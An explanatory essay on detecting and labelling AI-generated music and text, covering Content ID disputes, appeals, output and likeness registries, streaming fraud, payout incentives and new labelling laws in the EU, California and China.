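YouTube publishes the number of disputes, which was about 12.8 million in 2025, or 35,000 a day. It also publishes the deadlines, but those give only the longest time a claimant may take. The number of open disputes depends on the typical wait:

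open disputes = new disputes per day × average wait in days

If claimants took the full 30 days every time, about 1.06 million disputes would be open at once, compared with about 350,000 if they took 10 days on average. YouTube's published totals don't include an average wait. EFF says creators have reported waits well beyond 30 days, with no helpline, but those reports don't show how common such delays are.

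The number of claims that expire unanswered would help show whether claimants are overwhelmed, but Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* doesn't separate these from claims that owners chose to release. In Berkowitz's small study, most disputed claims expired, which suggests that claimants may often not respond. They may have too many disputes to review, or most disputes may not be worth their time.

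If the deadlines work as written, a claimant who falls behind loses claims and the queue can't keep growing. That protects uploaders who dispute a match, although they may have to wait a month.

Google Search shows how automated requests can make human review impossible. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google processed more than 5 billion requests to remove links in 2025, up from 250,000 a year about 15 years earlier. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of them.

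Reviewing roughly 14 million links a day for one minute each would take about 233,000 hours of work daily, or 29,000 people on eight-hour shifts, so Google almost certainly uses software for most of these decisions. It removed about 54% of the links and took no action on about 3% because it saw a problem with the request. The other 43% either weren't in its search index (35%) or had already been reported (8%).

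Google processed the requests, so this isn't evidence of a backlog. It isn't evidence of widespread error either, since Link-Busters has a good record and reports mainly pirate libraries. But TorrentFreak notes that Google is good at spotting mistaken requests if the site has a certain audience and reputation, which suggests mistakes about little-known sites are more likely to get through.

People who dispute AI labels could use software in the same way. Someone who uploads thousands of generated songs could use it to dispute every label automatically, at almost no cost. A musician with one wrongly labelled song would wait in the same queue as all those disputes.

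### Appealing an AI label

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 large social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Thirteen platforms said they automatically labelled AI-generated content that users hadn't disclosed. Only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, described a way to appeal the label. Others may have an appeal button that their policy pages don't mention, or may have added one since.

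Only Medium, a platform for written work, said that people review what its detection tools flag as AI content. This should catch some mistakes before they affect a writer, but a reviewer who has only the finished text may judge it no better than the software does.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act also lets users of all but the smallest platforms complain if a platform removes a post or makes it less visible. They can then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, but its decisions don't bind the platform. A musician whose song drops out of recommendations could have grounds for a complaint, though it is less clear that a label alone would be enough.

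A Content ID dispute also has a claimant who can lose by not answering. With an AI label, the platform often both applies the label and decides the appeal. Unless its rules require removing the label when an appeal goes unanswered, the label can stay for as long as the platform does nothing.

### How many people would object, and who would they be?

Suppose again that Deezer receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day and as many human-made ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human-made tracks, it would mislabel 900 a day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 300 hours, which would require about 38 people working eight-hour days.

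| Share of wrongly flagged musicians who object | Disputes per day | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51%, as for Content ID claims | 5 | 1.5 |
| 9.9%, as for web form removals | 89 | 30 |
| All of them | 900 | 300 |

The same detector, making the same 900 errors, could produce any of these figures. A platform in the first row could report only five complaints a day from human musicians, and its system would look almost perfect. Musicians might object more often than that, since the Content ID rate covers all claims, including the many correct ones. The 1% is also only an illustration. If Deezer's detector is as accurate as the company advertises, one person could review all its wrong flags.

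The table leaves out people who did use AI and object anyway. If the detector catches nearly all of the 90,000 AI tracks and their uploaders also object at a rate of 0.51%, they would file about 459 disputes a day, compared with five from wrongly flagged musicians. Only about 1% of disputes would be justified, so a reviewer who rejected all of them would be right about 99% of the time while turning away every musician with a genuine complaint.

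Uploaders of AI tracks may object less often than this because they know the label is right, or more often because money is at stake. Either way, the platform can't judge its appeals process by the share of disputes that succeed. A better check would be to secretly add recordings known to be human-made to the queue and count how many the reviewers clear.

### Proving how something was made

In a copyright dispute, the claimant can usually compare the upload with the reference file, and the uploader can produce a licence. Forged documents and unclear ownership make some cases hard, but both sides are arguing about a known work. A musician accused of using AI, however, has to prove how a song was made, and the finished recording may contain no reliable evidence of that.

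Project files can help, because they may show separate instruments, edits and abandoned versions. Dated drafts and session recordings can support them. But a cheat could fake such files, and an honest musician who records everything in one take may have few to show. Signed metadata created during the work would be harder to fake afterwards, but it could still accurately record a person playing a tune that AI composed.

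Illustrators have already faced this problem. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese community where people pay artists for custom anime-style pictures. Some accusations began with a platform. Mihuashi, a site where people commission art, flagged one artist's images as AI-generated, and the artist protested publicly. Another artist learned they were under suspicion from a warning on their shop page.

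Members of this community sometimes settle such accusations with a livestreamed drawing contest called an "AI duidu", from a Chinese word for a bet. The accuser and the artist often each give money to an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of a commission. The artist then draws a new picture on camera, usually of a subject chosen by the accuser, which is sometimes revealed only after the stream starts. Experienced artists and buyers compare its technique with that of the disputed picture and vote on whether AI made the disputed one. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided the artist had used AI.

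One advantage of this arrangement over Content ID and automatic labels is that an accuser can lose money by being wrong. But it tests whether the artist can draw rather than whether they drew the disputed picture. A skilled artist could have used AI to save time, and a nervous one could draw badly in front of hundreds of strangers. One accuser acknowledged that a refusal to take part couldn't be decisive evidence because many artists are socially anxious, but people may still see it as a sign of guilt.

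Volunteering proof can make things worse. One artist posted a video of a picture in progress, and viewers became more suspicious because the draft hardly changed. Another artist's video began with finished line work and no sketch. Both may have been cheating, but an honest artist with an unusual way of working would look the same. The rules can also be unclear. One accused artist believed that completing the drawing by hand would be enough to win, and learned otherwise only after losing the vote.

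Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in these contests. The accused artist won none of the contests they list. The accuser won or the contest was cancelled, except in two still in progress. This doesn't show that accused artists always lose, because only three of the 17 had been accused and the researchers found participants through public posts about the contests. One of the three accused artists had reported online bullying to the police.

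A large platform couldn't check 900 songs a day with live tests. The drawing contests normally last about two hours, so 900 tests would take 1,800 hours a day, six times as long as the 20-minute reviews. Many musicians also couldn't take such a test. A singer can perform a song again on camera, but a producer who spent three weeks assembling a track from samples can't repeat that work in an afternoon.

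## Would a registry of AI outputs or of people's likenesses work better?

If AI music companies kept a fingerprint of every song their generators made, a platform and a musician who disagreed about whether a song was AI-generated could check it against those fingerprints. Such an output registry can recognise AI content even after editing, but only if the generator's company takes part. In a likeness registry, people enrol their face or voice, and the platform searches uploads for AI imitations of it. This can work whichever generator made the imitation, but it protects only people who enrol, and it can't detect an AI song that imitates nobody.

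### Looking up text in a store of past answers

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a company running a language model store everything the model writes. The system converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a teacher submits an essay, the system converts it the same way and looks for the most similar stored answer:

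score = max over *i* of (*y*′ · *y*ᵢ) ÷ (|*y*′| × |*y*ᵢ|)

Here *y*′ is the essay's vector and *y*ᵢ is the vector of stored answer *i*. A copied answer scores 1 and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. The system reports a match if the score is above a threshold the company chose. Suppose paraphrases usually score about 0.8, and essays that students wrote themselves on the same subject score about 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would then separate most of them.

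They also tried BM25, a standard search method that matches texts by shared words, giving rare ones more weight. To attack both versions, they trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole passages and reorder their content. The table shows results for answers from GPT2-XL, an early language model, with every method set to flag 1% of human-written texts.

| Method | Unaltered answers found | Heavily paraphrased answers found |
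|---|---|---|
| Registry, BM25 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Registry, vectors | 100% | 87.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's 2023 AI detector | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| DetectGPT, another AI detector | 74.9% | 7.6% |

BM25 probably did better than the vectors because a paraphrase tends to keep names and technical terms.

This registry held only 3,000 answers. In a larger test, growing the registry from 1 million to 15 million passages reduced the share of paraphrases found from 98.3% to 97.3% for text modelled on old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text modelled on Wikipedia. The drop may be larger for Wikipedia because encyclopaedia articles resemble each other more. BM25 also needed about 50 words to search with to work well. With only 20, it found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases.

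For a registry of AI outputs, accuracy is a bigger obstacle than storage. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, and Krishna and colleagues estimated that its answers would fill 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. They could not test accuracy at that size because generating a billion answers would have cost about $1 million. They also thought a 1% false positive rate was probably too high for real use. At that rate, a university checking 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100.

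Better writing by AI models doesn't make a registry less accurate, because a registry only has to recognise something it has stored. This is a lasting advantage over AI detectors, which have less evidence to use as machine writing gets closer to human writing.

Later evidence is thinner and less favourable. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which paraphrasing a text five times in a row caused a 75% drop in detection accuracy. It was unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning, and a cheating student might not want to hand them in if they didn't. Krishna and colleagues had avoided repeated paraphrasing because they expected the meaning to drift too far. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists stored outputs as an effective defence against paraphrase, but it cites earlier research for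 this.

### Registering songs when a generator makes them

A music registry can store an ordinary audio fingerprint of each AI-generated song, with the generator's name and the time it finished the song. A streaming service checks every upload against the registry, much as YouTube checks uploads against its reference files, and can label a matching song, limit its earnings or refuse it.

Matching a song against the registry doesn't depend on traces of AI in the audio, so a new decoder or a low-quality MP3 is much less of a problem than for an AI detector. The registry also identifies a source, which an AI detector usually can't do. But changes in speed and pitch can still hide a song from a matcher that isn't built to handle them. Audible Magic has found that a significant number of altered uploads differ from the original by 20% or more.

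Udio agreed to a registry of this kind in April 2025. Audible Magic (2025) announced that it would fingerprint Udio's songs as they were generated and build a database from them. The two companies called this a "content control pipeline" that would let streaming services and distributors identify Udio's tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*. According to Music AI, which had worked with Audible Magic before, Udio planned to introduce the pipeline over the following months, and what platforms would do after a match was still undefined. There seem to be no public figures on how many platforms search the database or how many songs they have found.

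When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, the companies announced that Udio would add fingerprinting and filtering, and keep users' songs inside a "walled garden" while it prepared a licensed service. If songs stay on Udio, other platforms have less need to recognise them, and a registry mainly helps to catch copies that get out anyway.

Universal and Sony had no such agreement with Suno by October 2026, when they were still suing it. That month they asked a court to make the distributor DistroKid reveal how many AI songs were reaching streaming services (Houghton, 2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). Comparing DistroKid's catalogue with a registry of Suno's songs would directly answer part of that question. Suno had begun watermarking its audio instead in August (Tate, 2026, *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable*).

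Two other fingerprinting deals in AI music compare new material with human works, so neither would recognise an original AI song. Stable Audio uses Audible Magic to check recordings that users upload as a starting point for new songs, according to Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*. Universal and Sony are working with the company SoundPatrol on a tool that looks for copyrighted music inside AI tracks, according to RouteNote's *Can we finally detect copyrighted works in AI music?*.

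YouTube, which already runs Content ID, finds fully AI songs using its own detection technology, disclosures by uploaders and watermarks, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026). An output registry is not among the reported methods.

### How much AI music would a registry find?

A registry can find a song only if the generator takes part and the matcher recognises the upload. If participating generators make 70% of AI tracks and the matcher recognises 95% of those, the registry finds 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of all AI tracks. The other rows show what happens if one of these figures changes.

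| Situation | Tracks from participating generators | Share of those recognised | AI tracks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Perfect matcher | 70% | 100% | 70.0% |
| More generators join | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| One in five tracks moves to other generators | 56% | 95% | 53.2% |

Perfecting the matcher would add only 3.5 percentage points, while signing up generators that make another 20% of AI tracks would add 19 points. The last row is the most worrying, because the people who switch generators will mostly be those with a reason to hide. The registry would still find most AI songs, but it would miss all the songs from people who had switched generators to avoid it.

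Content ID has gaps too, since many independent labels never register their recordings. But the owner decides whether a song is in Content ID's database, and an uploader who wants to use a particular hit can't change that. With AI music, the uploader controls whether a track is registered, because they choose the generator. Someone who needs 500 passable background tracks has little reason to care which company's software made them.

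Open models are the hardest for a registry of outputs to cover, because people can run them on their own computers without sending the output to anyone. The registry could still make evasion less attractive if it covered all the best generators and the alternatives sounded worse.

If a generator joins late, a platform can recheck old uploads, but only against songs that the generator kept or fingerprinted at the time.

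### False matches, planted songs and private drafts

Deezer's roughly 90,000 AI tracks a day add up to 33 million a year. With a registry of that size, keeping false matches to one upload in a thousand would require an error rate of about one in 33 billion per comparison. That may be possible for full songs, which give a matcher a lot to compare, but it would be much harder for a short drum loop or a two-line email.

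Some false matches do little harm. If the system confuses two similar songs from the same generator, it still correctly identifies the upload as AI-made, though it may attribute it to the wrong account. False matches are harmful when the system labels a person's own work as AI-made because it resembles something in the registry.

A registry of AI outputs can wrongly flag human writing because language models sometimes repeat text from their training data. If a chatbot recites the Gettysburg Address, the registry stores it as the chatbot's output, and anyone who quotes the speech can trigger a match. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data too, so that the system can recognise text the model has memorised.

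Someone could also cause this kind of mistake deliberately. Suno, Udio and Cassette let users upload recordings to guide a new song, according to Water & Music. If someone uploaded a human musician's recording and the generator returned something very close to it, the registry could store a fingerprint that the musician's own upload would match. A copyright check might not prevent this, because many independent songs aren't in any copyright database. A reliable timestamp would clear a musician who had released the song first, but not one whose demo had leaked before release.

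Privacy is a further difficulty, especially with text. A manager who suspects that an employee used a chatbot to draft a complaint could search the registry for guesses at its wording, and might learn that somebody had asked the chatbot for such a text. Krishna and colleagues recommend limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, returning only a yes or no, and restricting the number of searches.

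Those limits would also hinder people who want to evade detection, because they couldn't copy the registry and test paraphrases on their own computers. They would have to send each attempt to the company, which could watch for a series of nearly identical searches. But a student accused by a teacher would also need the company's permission to check the result, and an answer of only "yes" wouldn't show which stored answer had matched.

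### How YouTube's likeness detection works

*Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that "I'm Back", an AI-generated track imitating Eminem's voice, spread on YouTube in September 2026. A fingerprint of Eminem's real recordings can't recognise a new recording, however much the voice sounds like his. Likeness detection is meant for such cases.

YouTube's likeness detection tool began with faces. YouTube opened it to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025 and to all adult creators in May 2026, though not in every country, according to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026). Celebrities can use it without a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026).

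To enrol, a person submits a government ID and a short selfie video, and waits up to five days for YouTube to verify them. YouTube uses the video, along with images from the person's own uploads, to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. It then scans each new upload once for faces that match the template and seem to be AI-generated. YouTube compares the system to Content ID, except that the system searches for a person instead of a copyrighted work.

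The enrolled person reviews the matches and can leave a video up, ask for its removal on privacy grounds or, if it reuses their own footage, send a copyright request. YouTube decides whether to grant a privacy request, and it may keep a video up if it is parody or satire. When someone complains about an AI imitation, YouTube gives the uploader 48 hours to respond, according to Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You*.

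Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. The uploader gets no strike and can dispute the claim. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds for a dispute: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, AI did not make or alter the video, or the person doesn't appear in it. YouTube's announcement gave neither a deadline for reviewing these disputes nor the share that succeed.

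On 4 December 2026, YouTube began extending the system to singing voices. According to Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, the system scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice. The artist or a representative can then request removal or leave the content up. They can't yet take the revenue from that content, as Content ID allows, according to Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*.

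Detection of speaking voices is a separate project. In early October, Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026* reported that YouTube planned to add it later in the year to make matches more accurate.

### Real recordings and similar voices

Content ID only has to recognise a recording, while a likeness system has to recognise a person and also establish that AI made the imitation. The second step has the same difficulties as any other AI detection, and YouTube acknowledges that its face-matching tool may show people real footage of themselves.

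This could be a bigger problem for singers, because popular ones appear in so many genuine recordings. Suppose YouTube has 10,000 uploads with a singer's real voice and 50 with AI imitations. If the system finds all 50 but also mistakes 1% of the real recordings for AI, the singer will see 150 matches, and 100 of them will be real recordings. YouTube could leave out recordings that Content ID already recognises, but that wouldn't help with a fan's video of a concert.

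Some people also sound alike. If an unrelated voice had a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given artist, about 1% of unrelated voices would match someone in a registry of 10,000 artists. If 90,000 AI songs arrived in a day, each with a different voice that wasn't meant to imitate anyone, about 900 would match an artist by accident. These rates are only illustrative, but a likeness registry, like an output registry, produces more false matches as it grows.

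If the system wrongly decides that a tribute singer's voice is an AI copy of a star's, the singer may have to perform live to prove otherwise. But a privacy complaint also has to show that the person is "uniquely identifiable", according to Tech.co. A vague resemblance between two voices shouldn't be enough, although a title or thumbnail naming the star could make the complaint much stronger.

Parody can make a correct match lead to the wrong action. If a comedian uses AI to make a politician sing about a broken promise, the system may identify the politician correctly, but YouTube still has to decide whether the video should stay up. Uploaders can't avoid that decision by labelling the video as AI-generated, because YouTube doesn't treat a label as permission to use someone's likeness.

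### Would people abuse it?

Enrolling as someone else is harder than falsely claiming to own a song. Content ID accepted MediaMuv's claims to thousands of titles, but an impostor trying to enrol would need an ID and a selfie video that both passed YouTube's checks. The impostor would also have less to gain, since a likeness match brings no revenue. That could change if YouTube lets artists earn money from imitations. Diab told Flynn that giving artists control "may lead to future opportunities".

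The identity check can't stop people from making false claims about genuine videos of themselves. YouTube opened the face tool to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026. A politician in that group could report a genuine but embarrassing match as fake. The uploader could answer that AI did not alter the video, but might struggle to prove it before an election. *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that YouTube wouldn't tell Axios who was in the pilot, even when asked specifically about President Trump.

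Enrolment also has privacy drawbacks. YouTube keeps the selfie video, the person's legal name and the template for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they turn the tool off. It also has to scan the faces of people who haven't enrolled, including children, to find those who have. YouTube says it discards those scans immediately and can't use them to identify anyone else.

### What the public figures leave out

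YouTube doesn't appear to have published how many people have enrolled, how many matches they have received, or how many removals have followed. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* quotes it describing removals as "very small". That could mean that harmful imitations are rare, that the system misses them, or that people choose to leave most of them up. The description also predates the likeness claims introduced in August and the singing-voice tool.

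There also seems to be no public test of how easily uploaders can evade the system. YouTube calls the face tool experimental and asks people to report imitations it misses. The tool scans each upload only once, so an improved version won't find an imitation that an earlier version missed unless YouTube changes that rule or someone uploads the video again. If the singing-voice tool works the same way, it won't find the original upload of the fake Eminem song.

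A likeness registry should still be harder to evade than an output registry in one respect. Switching to an open model doesn't remove the likeness, and an uploader who distorts a voice enough to escape detection may also make it unrecognisable to fans. But software and people may recognise voices differently, so some changes might fool only the software. An uploader can also imitate a singer who hasn't enrolled, or use a generated voice that doesn't belong to anyone.

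## Who has a reason to make AI provenance work?

Most people who would benefit from reliable AI provenance are not the ones who would pay for it. Content ID largely avoids this problem because the rights holder who supplies a reference file also collects the money when the file matches a video. A company that marks its AI output earns nothing when somebody detects the mark. But in music streaming, income has begun to depend on whether AI made a song, which gives record labels a reason to want detection and some uploaders a reason to evade it.

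### Why Content ID has lasted

Rights holders supply reference files because they can earn money from the matches. TorrentFreak reports that they monetize more than 90% of claims and had received $12 billion by the end of 2024. Errors in the database cost them little, since a wrong claim usually takes money from someone else.

YouTube's motive is less obvious, because the safe harbour doesn't require it to filter uploads. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, asks why platforms would then invest up to $100 million in a filtering system. One reason is that it keeps copyright owners from suing and may prepare a platform for stricter laws. The more important reason is that the platform takes a share of the advertising income, which for YouTube appears to be about 40–50%. If YouTube kept that share throughout, paying out $12 billion would have left it with $8–12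 billion. Without the system, some of those videos would still have carried advertisements, but owners would probably have had many others removed.

Uploaders fare worst under this deal, but many can accept it. Grosse Ruse-Khan mentions a video of a surprise marriage proposal, set to an indie-pop song, that reached 14 million viewers. If the song's owner claims such a video, the couple lose any advertising income but can still share it with their friends. Many small channels can't earn advertising money anyway, so they lose no income when a video is claimed.

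| Party | Gain from Content ID | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holders | Income from other people's videos | Supplying files and managing claims |
| YouTube | Advertising income and fewer lawsuits | Building and running the system |
| Uploaders who use others' music | The video usually stays up | Advertising income |
| Uploaders who face wrong claims | Almost nothing | Income, time and the risk of a strike |

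Grosse Ruse-Khan argues that platforms and copyright owners together exploit users' work, including work that copyright law allows. The people who lose most from wrong claims have little influence over the system, so it can make many mistakes and still suit those who run it.

### Who would pay for AI provenance?

Suppose a company's image generator adds a watermark to a fake photograph of a flood, and a newspaper finds the mark before publishing the photograph. The newspaper and its readers benefit, but the company that paid for the watermark earns nothing and may get bad publicity, because the mark shows that its software made the fake.

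| Party | Gain from AI provenance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generator companies | Legal compliance, reputation, and a way to keep AI output out of their training data | Adding marks, running detectors and perhaps losing customers |
| People who run open models | Proof of origin, if they want it | An extra step, and less income if platforms penalise AI content |
| Platforms | Less fraud and better relations with record labels | Checking uploads, handling appeals and losing some content |
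| Honest users | Knowing what they are looking at; more income for human artists | Wrong labels, and lower income for those who disclose AI use |
| Deceivers | More trust in a forged record or an unmarked fake | Lost income or accounts if detected |

A company that marks its AI output when its competitors don't may lose customers, even if the marks do no harm. When Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark text from its model Claude, people disputed whether watermarking makes AI writing worse. Experts rejected claims that it does, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). A law that covers every company removes much of the disadvantage of adding marks. It does less about open models, because people who run one on their own computers can often switch off the step that adds the mark.

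Platforms have mixed motives. Google owns YouTube, which has to deal with AI music, and also makes the music generator Lyria. A strict rule against AI music on YouTube would please record labels but make Lyria less useful.

In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% agreed that platforms should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). But only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI music, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. A label might therefore turn some listeners away from an AI song, but not most of them.

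The survey also found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI music. Deezer compared this with its own data on more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026. Nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI track.

That comparison depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-made songs and a newcomer brings 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Deezer advertises a rate below 0.01%, which would put the chance under 10%. So the 57% is mostly real if Deezer's advertised rate is right, but a rate of 0.1% could produce the whole figure by mistake. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about hidden AI music.

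### When does hiding AI music pay?

Hiding a song's origin pays if the expected income is greater than the cost of altering the song plus the expected loss from getting caught:

(1 − *d*) × *R* > *c* + *d* × *L*

Here *R* is the income if nobody detects the song, *c* is the cost of altering it, *d* is the chance of detection, and *L* is whatever else the uploader loses when caught, such as income from other songs on the same account. Rearranging gives the chance of detection below which hiding pays:

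*d* < (*R* − *c*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

Suppose a song would earn $100 and altering it costs $2.

| Further loss if caught | Hiding pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| $0 | 98% |
| $100 | 49% |
| $400 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 9% |

If an uploader who is caught loses only the song's income, altering songs to evade detection stays profitable even when the detector catches 95% of them. If getting caught also costs $400, catching one altered song in four is enough to make evasion unprofitable. Raising the cost of alteration from $2 to $20 has less effect, lowering the detection rate needed only from 20% to 16%.

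The detector that Dugelay and colleagues tested caught only about 16% of pitch-shifted AI songs, so using a pitch shift to evade it would be profitable even with a $400 penalty.

The further loss also depends on whether the platform knows who the uploader is. Someone who can open a new account under another name loses little when the platform closes the old one. Identity checks can therefore deter evasion even if the detector doesn't improve.

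### Fake listeners for AI songs

In October 2026, Wendel reported that fully AI tracks accounted for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, although they made up more than half of new deliveries on peak days. Deezer judged that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that software played the song to generate royalties. If 85% is right, people listening to AI music accounted for only 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

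Deezer concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, but the figures support a narrower conclusion because they count streams, not songs or uploaders. A few people with many bots could produce most of the fake streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone plays. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of recommendations, which reduces genuine listening and so raises the fraudulent share of streams. The company withholds royalties from streams it judges fraudulent. In July 2026 it also announced that it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*).

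For years, Michael Smith of North Carolina uploaded AI-generated songs and had bots play them, using up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, as Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*. According to The Source's *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8M Fake AI Artist Botting Fraud* (2026), the operation averaged about 660,000 fake streams a day across thousands of tracks and brought in more than $1.2 million a year, which works out to about half a cent per stream.

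AI helped Smith by supplying enough songs to spread the streams thinly. A single song with 660,000 plays a day would look like a worldwide hit, but spread across 10,000 songs, that is only 66 plays each. Spotify pays only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams a year, and has said this rule helps keep AI tracks from earning money. Smith's songs would have easily met that threshold, since 66 plays a day is about 24,000 a year.

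But a platform could catch this kind of fraud without knowing that AI made the songs. In one month of 2023, the bots generated 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Even spread over 10,000 accounts, that is about 270 streams per account per day. Streaming services noticed suspicious activity and questioned Smith, who lied to them, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026).

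Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years.

It was the first US conviction for streaming fraud. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people commit this fraud because of a "perceived lack of a legal risk". The same calculation shows why. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $8.09 million, would have to return all of it if caught, and would pay $10 million to avoid prison. Ignoring running costs, the fraud is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 8.09 ÷ (8.09 + 10), or about 45%. With one US conviction so far, few people would guess that the chance is close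 to that high.

Smith's crime involved fake listeners. An uploader who hides a song's AI origin but has a real audience probably risks losing little more than the income and the account.

### YouTube's new payout rule

On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that it was starting to exclude fully AI tracks from its music subscription payouts. Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded-music partnerships, wrote that subscribers' money should benefit the people who make music. Fully AI tracks may still earn advertising income, and music that someone made with AI assistance stays eligible for both, according to Flynn. Tidal went further and announced a ban on fully AI music from 9 December.

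Streaming services usually divide subscription income among everyone whose music people play, so excluding some tracks leaves more for the rest. If AI tracks have the same 1–3% of streams on YouTube as on Deezer, excluding them would give other tracks about 1–3% more. A musician earning $1,000 a year from subscriptions would gain $10 to $31, probably too little to justify campaigning for it. But a company whose artists account for 30% of the other streams would gain up to $9,000 for every $1 million in the pool. The gain is smaller if the platform already withholds payment for fake streams.

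Large record companies therefore have a financial reason to press YouTube for better detection. Universal Music, for example, praised the decision. This financial incentive is the closest thing in AI provenance to the payments that keep rights holders supplying references to Content ID.

The rule lowers income for all uploaders of AI music, but honest ones lose more. Suppose an AI song would earn $90 from subscriptions and $10 from advertising, and hiding its origin costs $2. Before the rule, an uploader who disclosed AI use earned $100, and one who hid it earned $98. Under the rule, an uploader who discloses earns only the $10 from advertising. If YouTube detects half of the hidden songs and withholds only their subscription money, an uploader who hides AI use earns an average of $10 + 0.5 × $90 − $2 = $53.

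Hiding that a song is AI-made used to cost this uploader $2, and it now earns them $43 more than disclosing it. With no further penalty, hiding remains more profitable until YouTube detects about 98% of hidden songs. Some people will stop uploading AI music because it earns less, but those who continue have a much stronger reason to pass it off as human-made.

They also have a reason to add a little human work to the music. A person who sings over an AI backing track can say that AI only assisted, and the music may then qualify for the full payment. Diab told Flynn that "the fact that you used Lyria" doesn't mean a musician shouldn't earn revenue. Paying in full for AI-assisted music protects people who use AI as one tool among many, but it makes income depend on how much of a song a person made, which is harder to establish than whether AI was used at all. A musician whose work YouTube wrongly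 judges to be fully AI-generated will lose money as well as reputation.

### What the law now requires

Laws in the EU, California and China now require AI generator companies to mark their output, but these laws differ in what they require of the platforms where people see it.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026; platforms from 1 January 2027 | 1 September 2025 |
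| Who must mark | Providers of generative systems | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Providers of generation services |
| Who must detect or display | Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them; no general duty on platforms to check | Providers must offer a free detector; large platforms must find and show standard provenance data | Platforms must check for marks and show labels; users must declare AI content |
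| Robustness | Robust as far as technically feasible | Very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Depends on other laws |

The EU's December date comes from an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that gave existing systems four extra months. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems released on or after 2 August got no extension. The law covers synthetic audio, images, video and text.

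The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than a watermark is likely to cost.

It is harder to say when a company has broken the rule. Article 50(2) requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the current state of the art. Researchers have removed most published watermarks, so a company could argue that a removable mark is the best anyone can do.

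The EU's code of practice is meant to make the duty more concrete. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary set of practical steps (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026), so companies may still follow it closely.

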